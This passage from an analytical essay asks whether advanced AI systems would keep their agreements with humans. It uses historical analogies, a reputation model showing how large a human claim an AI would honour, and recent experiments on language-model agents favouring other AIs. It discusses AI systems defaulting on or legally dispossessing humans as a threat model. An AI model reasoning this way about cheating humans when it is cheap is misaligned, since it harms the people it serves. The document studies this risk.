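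He also argues that such lines tend to move. Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor known for the poem that begins "First they came", at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He had assumed the persecution would stop at a particular boundary, and he became a dissident when the regime crossed it and began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation.

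These arguments give some reason to doubt that AI systems would break faith only with humans, but they do not show that this limit would be unstable if they did. Slavery lasted a long time, while the Nazi definition of a Jew soon included members of Niemöller's own church. Perhaps the difference is how clearly the victims are separated from everyone else. It would be harder to dispossess humans without alarming anyone else if some humans had become digital copies running on the same computers as AI systems, and if humans and AI systems owned shares in the same firms.

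### Broken treaties with Native Americans

Both sides cite the treaties that Europeans and Americans made with Native Americans and later broke. Yudkowsky and Soares write that any damage the European powers expected to their reputations was not enough to make them keep their word. They suggest that other governments already did not fully trust these countries, so they had no spotless reputation to lose. The Europeans may also have cared little about betraying strangers who could no longer threaten them. In game-theory terms, they thought they were in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some European groups mostly kept their agreements.

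Assadi thinks the removal of the Cherokees gave other tribes good reason to refuse American offers. In the interview with Filan, he describes Jefferson's earlier policy as a partly coerced sale, in which the government offered a tribe ploughs and training in exchange for most of its land and recognised its borders around the rest. The Cherokees changed how they farmed and adopted a system of government like the American one. In his essay, Assadi blames Jackson's change of policy on racist ideology and a lack of police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land, and claims that the change worsened the costly Indian Wars.

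These claims are compatible because they concern different audiences. Other tribes had similar agreements with the same government, and settlers wanted their land too, so on Downs and Jones's account they had good reason to trust it less. A European government that had a trade treaty with the United States faced no such pressure from settlers, so it could disapprove of the removals without expecting the United States to break that treaty.

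Neither side establishes what tribal leaders or European diplomats concluded, or quotes any of them explaining a decision. Assadi says he is not an expert on this part of American history. To support his claim, he would need evidence that tribes turned down offers because of what had happened to the Cherokees. Settlers kept moving west, which might have led to the same wars even if Jackson had kept every agreement.

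Even if Assadi is right about the western tribes, the Cherokees still lost their land, because a later penalty helps the victim only if the government fears it before it acts. Brewster's point about temporary governments applies here, since Jackson's administration could take the land and leave its successors to fight the wars.

Assadi would answer that Jackson was not acting rationally, whereas the usual fear about AI concerns systems that pursue their goals rationally. That distinction is fair, but the case still weakens Assadi's hope that a shared system will protect humans. The Cherokees had signed treaties, changed how they farmed and copied American institutions, which took them a long way towards joining the system that dispossessed them.

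In an AI order, the weaker AI systems would be like the western tribes, and the strongest would be more like the European states. If a breach reduced trust only among the weaker systems, humans would be safe only as long as the strongest needed the weaker ones' cooperation.

### How large a claim reputation could protect

Even a small loss of trust might protect some human claims. Suppose an AI system's agreements with other AI systems are worth 200 to it in total, and defaulting on humans would reduce that value by 5%, or 10. The system would honour a human claim of 8 but default on one of 80.

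The loss depends on how other AI systems think a reliable system would treat humans. The table uses the same assumptions as before. The chance that the system is reliable starts at 0.8, unreliable systems default on humans with probability 0.9, and the value of the system's agreements is proportional to its partners' confidence that it will keep them. A reliable system keeps its promises to other AI systems with probability 0.9, and an unreliable system does so with probability 0.1.

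| Chance that a reliable system defaults on humans | Chance that the system is reliable, after a default | Loss on agreements with AI systems | Largest human claim it would honour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.75 | 5% | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 12% | 24 |
| 0.17 | 0.43 | 40% | 80 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 53% | 106 |

The claim of 80 is safe only if other AI systems believe that a reliable system would default on humans no more than about 17% of the time, while the claim of 8 is safe even if they believe it would default more than half the time.

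Splitting the large claim into ten payments of 8 would not help, because once the system had missed one payment it could stop making the others, saving 80 and losing 10. Spreading the claim over ten AI systems might work, because each would owe 8 and have 10 to lose. But if all ten defaulted together, the remaining AI systems might have too much to lose by shunning them all.

Growth would protect a fixed claim but not a claim to a share of income. If the system's agreements with other AI systems grew to 2,000 while the human claim stayed at 80, a 5% loss on those agreements would cost it 100, so it would pay the 80. A claim to a fixed share of its income would grow with the economy and be no safer than before. Humans who want a large, permanent share of what AI systems produce therefore need much stronger protection from reputation than those who want a fixed sum, and their position is closer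 to that of the mice.

### What would make a breach informative

Humans would be safer if defaulting on a human also showed other AI systems how the defaulter might treat them. Hanson's proposal that robots should keep the peace with humans under the law they use among themselves could have this effect. If the same courts heard disputes between AI systems and claims by humans, an AI system that ignored a judgment in a human's favour would be defying the judges its AI partners relied on. Those partners would care whether it obeyed the court, even if they did not care about the human.

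The weakness is that AI systems could change the law and so take almost everything from humans without breaking a promise. If they passed a rule that humans could not own property, a system that then took a human's property would be acting legally, and its partners would have no reason to think it unreliable. They could also leave human property rights in place but tax land or energy so heavily that working AI systems could pay and idle humans could not.

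Shared contracts would make it harder to default only on humans. Suppose an AI system owes 80 to a fund, half of which belongs to humans and half to other AI systems, and it can't tell who owns which part. If it defaults, it cheats AI systems too. In the last row of the table, a breach that clearly shows unreliability costs 106, so the system would pay. But if it could identify the human owners, it could default on their 40 at a cost of only 10. Humans would therefore need contracts that made it difficult to single them out, and AI systems would have to be willing to share those contracts with them.

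Refusing to pay a small claim might also reveal more about an AI system's reliability than refusing to pay a large one. On Guzman's account, a breach does the most damage when a reliable party would have kept the agreement, and an AI system with an income of thousands has a poor excuse for refusing to pay 8. Downs and Jones's value test suggests instead that the refusal would give partners in more valuable agreements little reason to worry, because an AI system that gets nothing from humans places little value on its agreements with them.

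Which view is right depends on why reliable AI systems would keep their promises. If they keep any promise as long as it requires them to give up little, a default on a small human claim would be alarming. But if they keep promises only to partners who are still useful, even a trivial human claim would be unsafe.

### How language models treat human and AI partners

Researchers have begun to test whether language models treat humans and other AI systems differently. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), 64 AI agents in two groups divided points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group when the other group was also made up of AI agents, but not when the researchers told them it was entirely human. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly that depends on believing the other party is human.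 When agents were unsure, the bias could return.

That is the opposite of what one would expect if current models already saw humans as hens. But the agents were dividing points between others and gave up nothing themselves. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents in groups with arbitrary names and tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Among the OpenAI models that had shown a sizeable group-label effect, the typical effect fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. Wang and colleagues' result may therefore exaggerate how much agents favour their own group, and it does not show that they would be fair to humans if they had to give something up.

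Models distinguish between human and AI opponents in games of strategy. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of one another all choose 0. Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against other AI systems than against humans. Those 21 typically guessed about 20 against humans, and 12 of them had a median guess of 0 against AI systems. Guessing 20 makes sense if people average 30, so these models may have judged correctly how people play. Expecting a partner to reason badly is also different from being willing to cheat them, although a system that expected humans not to notice a breach might be more tempted to commit one.

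Training a model on documents about people can change how much it trusts them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on documents that described users of AI assistants as either helpful or exploitative. The models then played a trust game in which they could send up to $10 to a partner, who received three times the amount sent and could return some of it. After seeing the partner make ten fair exchanges, models trained on the exploitative descriptions sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but only $3.70 to a user of AI assistants. Models trained on the helpful descriptions sent about $8.60 to either.

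When the partner was an AI agent with no record, the two kinds of training made less difference to how much the models sent. The distrust was mainly of the people the documents described. This suggests that a model can expect different things from different classes of partner. But Kumar and colleagues tested whether models trusted others, not whether the models were trustworthy. They also used specially trained open models, which may behave differently from the most capable systems.

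Chen's experiments come closest to testing what AI systems learn from one another's misconduct, though no humans took part. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents that saw a member of their own group caught cheating gave it nothing when they later divided points. They treated the rest of the group much as before. So a breach in one setting can damage an AI system's standing in another, even with agents it had not cheated. Some models, mostly older or smaller ones, were more lenient towards a cheat from their own group than towards one from the other group.

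Chen also found that agents copied what they had seen their group do. They showed little or no favouritism if its members had divided points equally, and agents on every model favoured the other group if its members had done so. Claude Opus 5.5 was a partial exception, because it copied generosity to the other group but mostly declined to copy favouritism towards its own. This copying fits the idea that either expectation about human claims could sustain itself, because AI systems might learn to honour or ignore the claims depending on what they saw others do.

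In a further test, the rest of the group publicly excused the cheat. Agents could give up a point to disavow it, and almost all of them did in the basic version of the scandal. In this test, the share that did so fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3. If AI systems behaved the same way when the victims were human, a default on humans might damage a system's reputation only until other AI systems began to excuse it.
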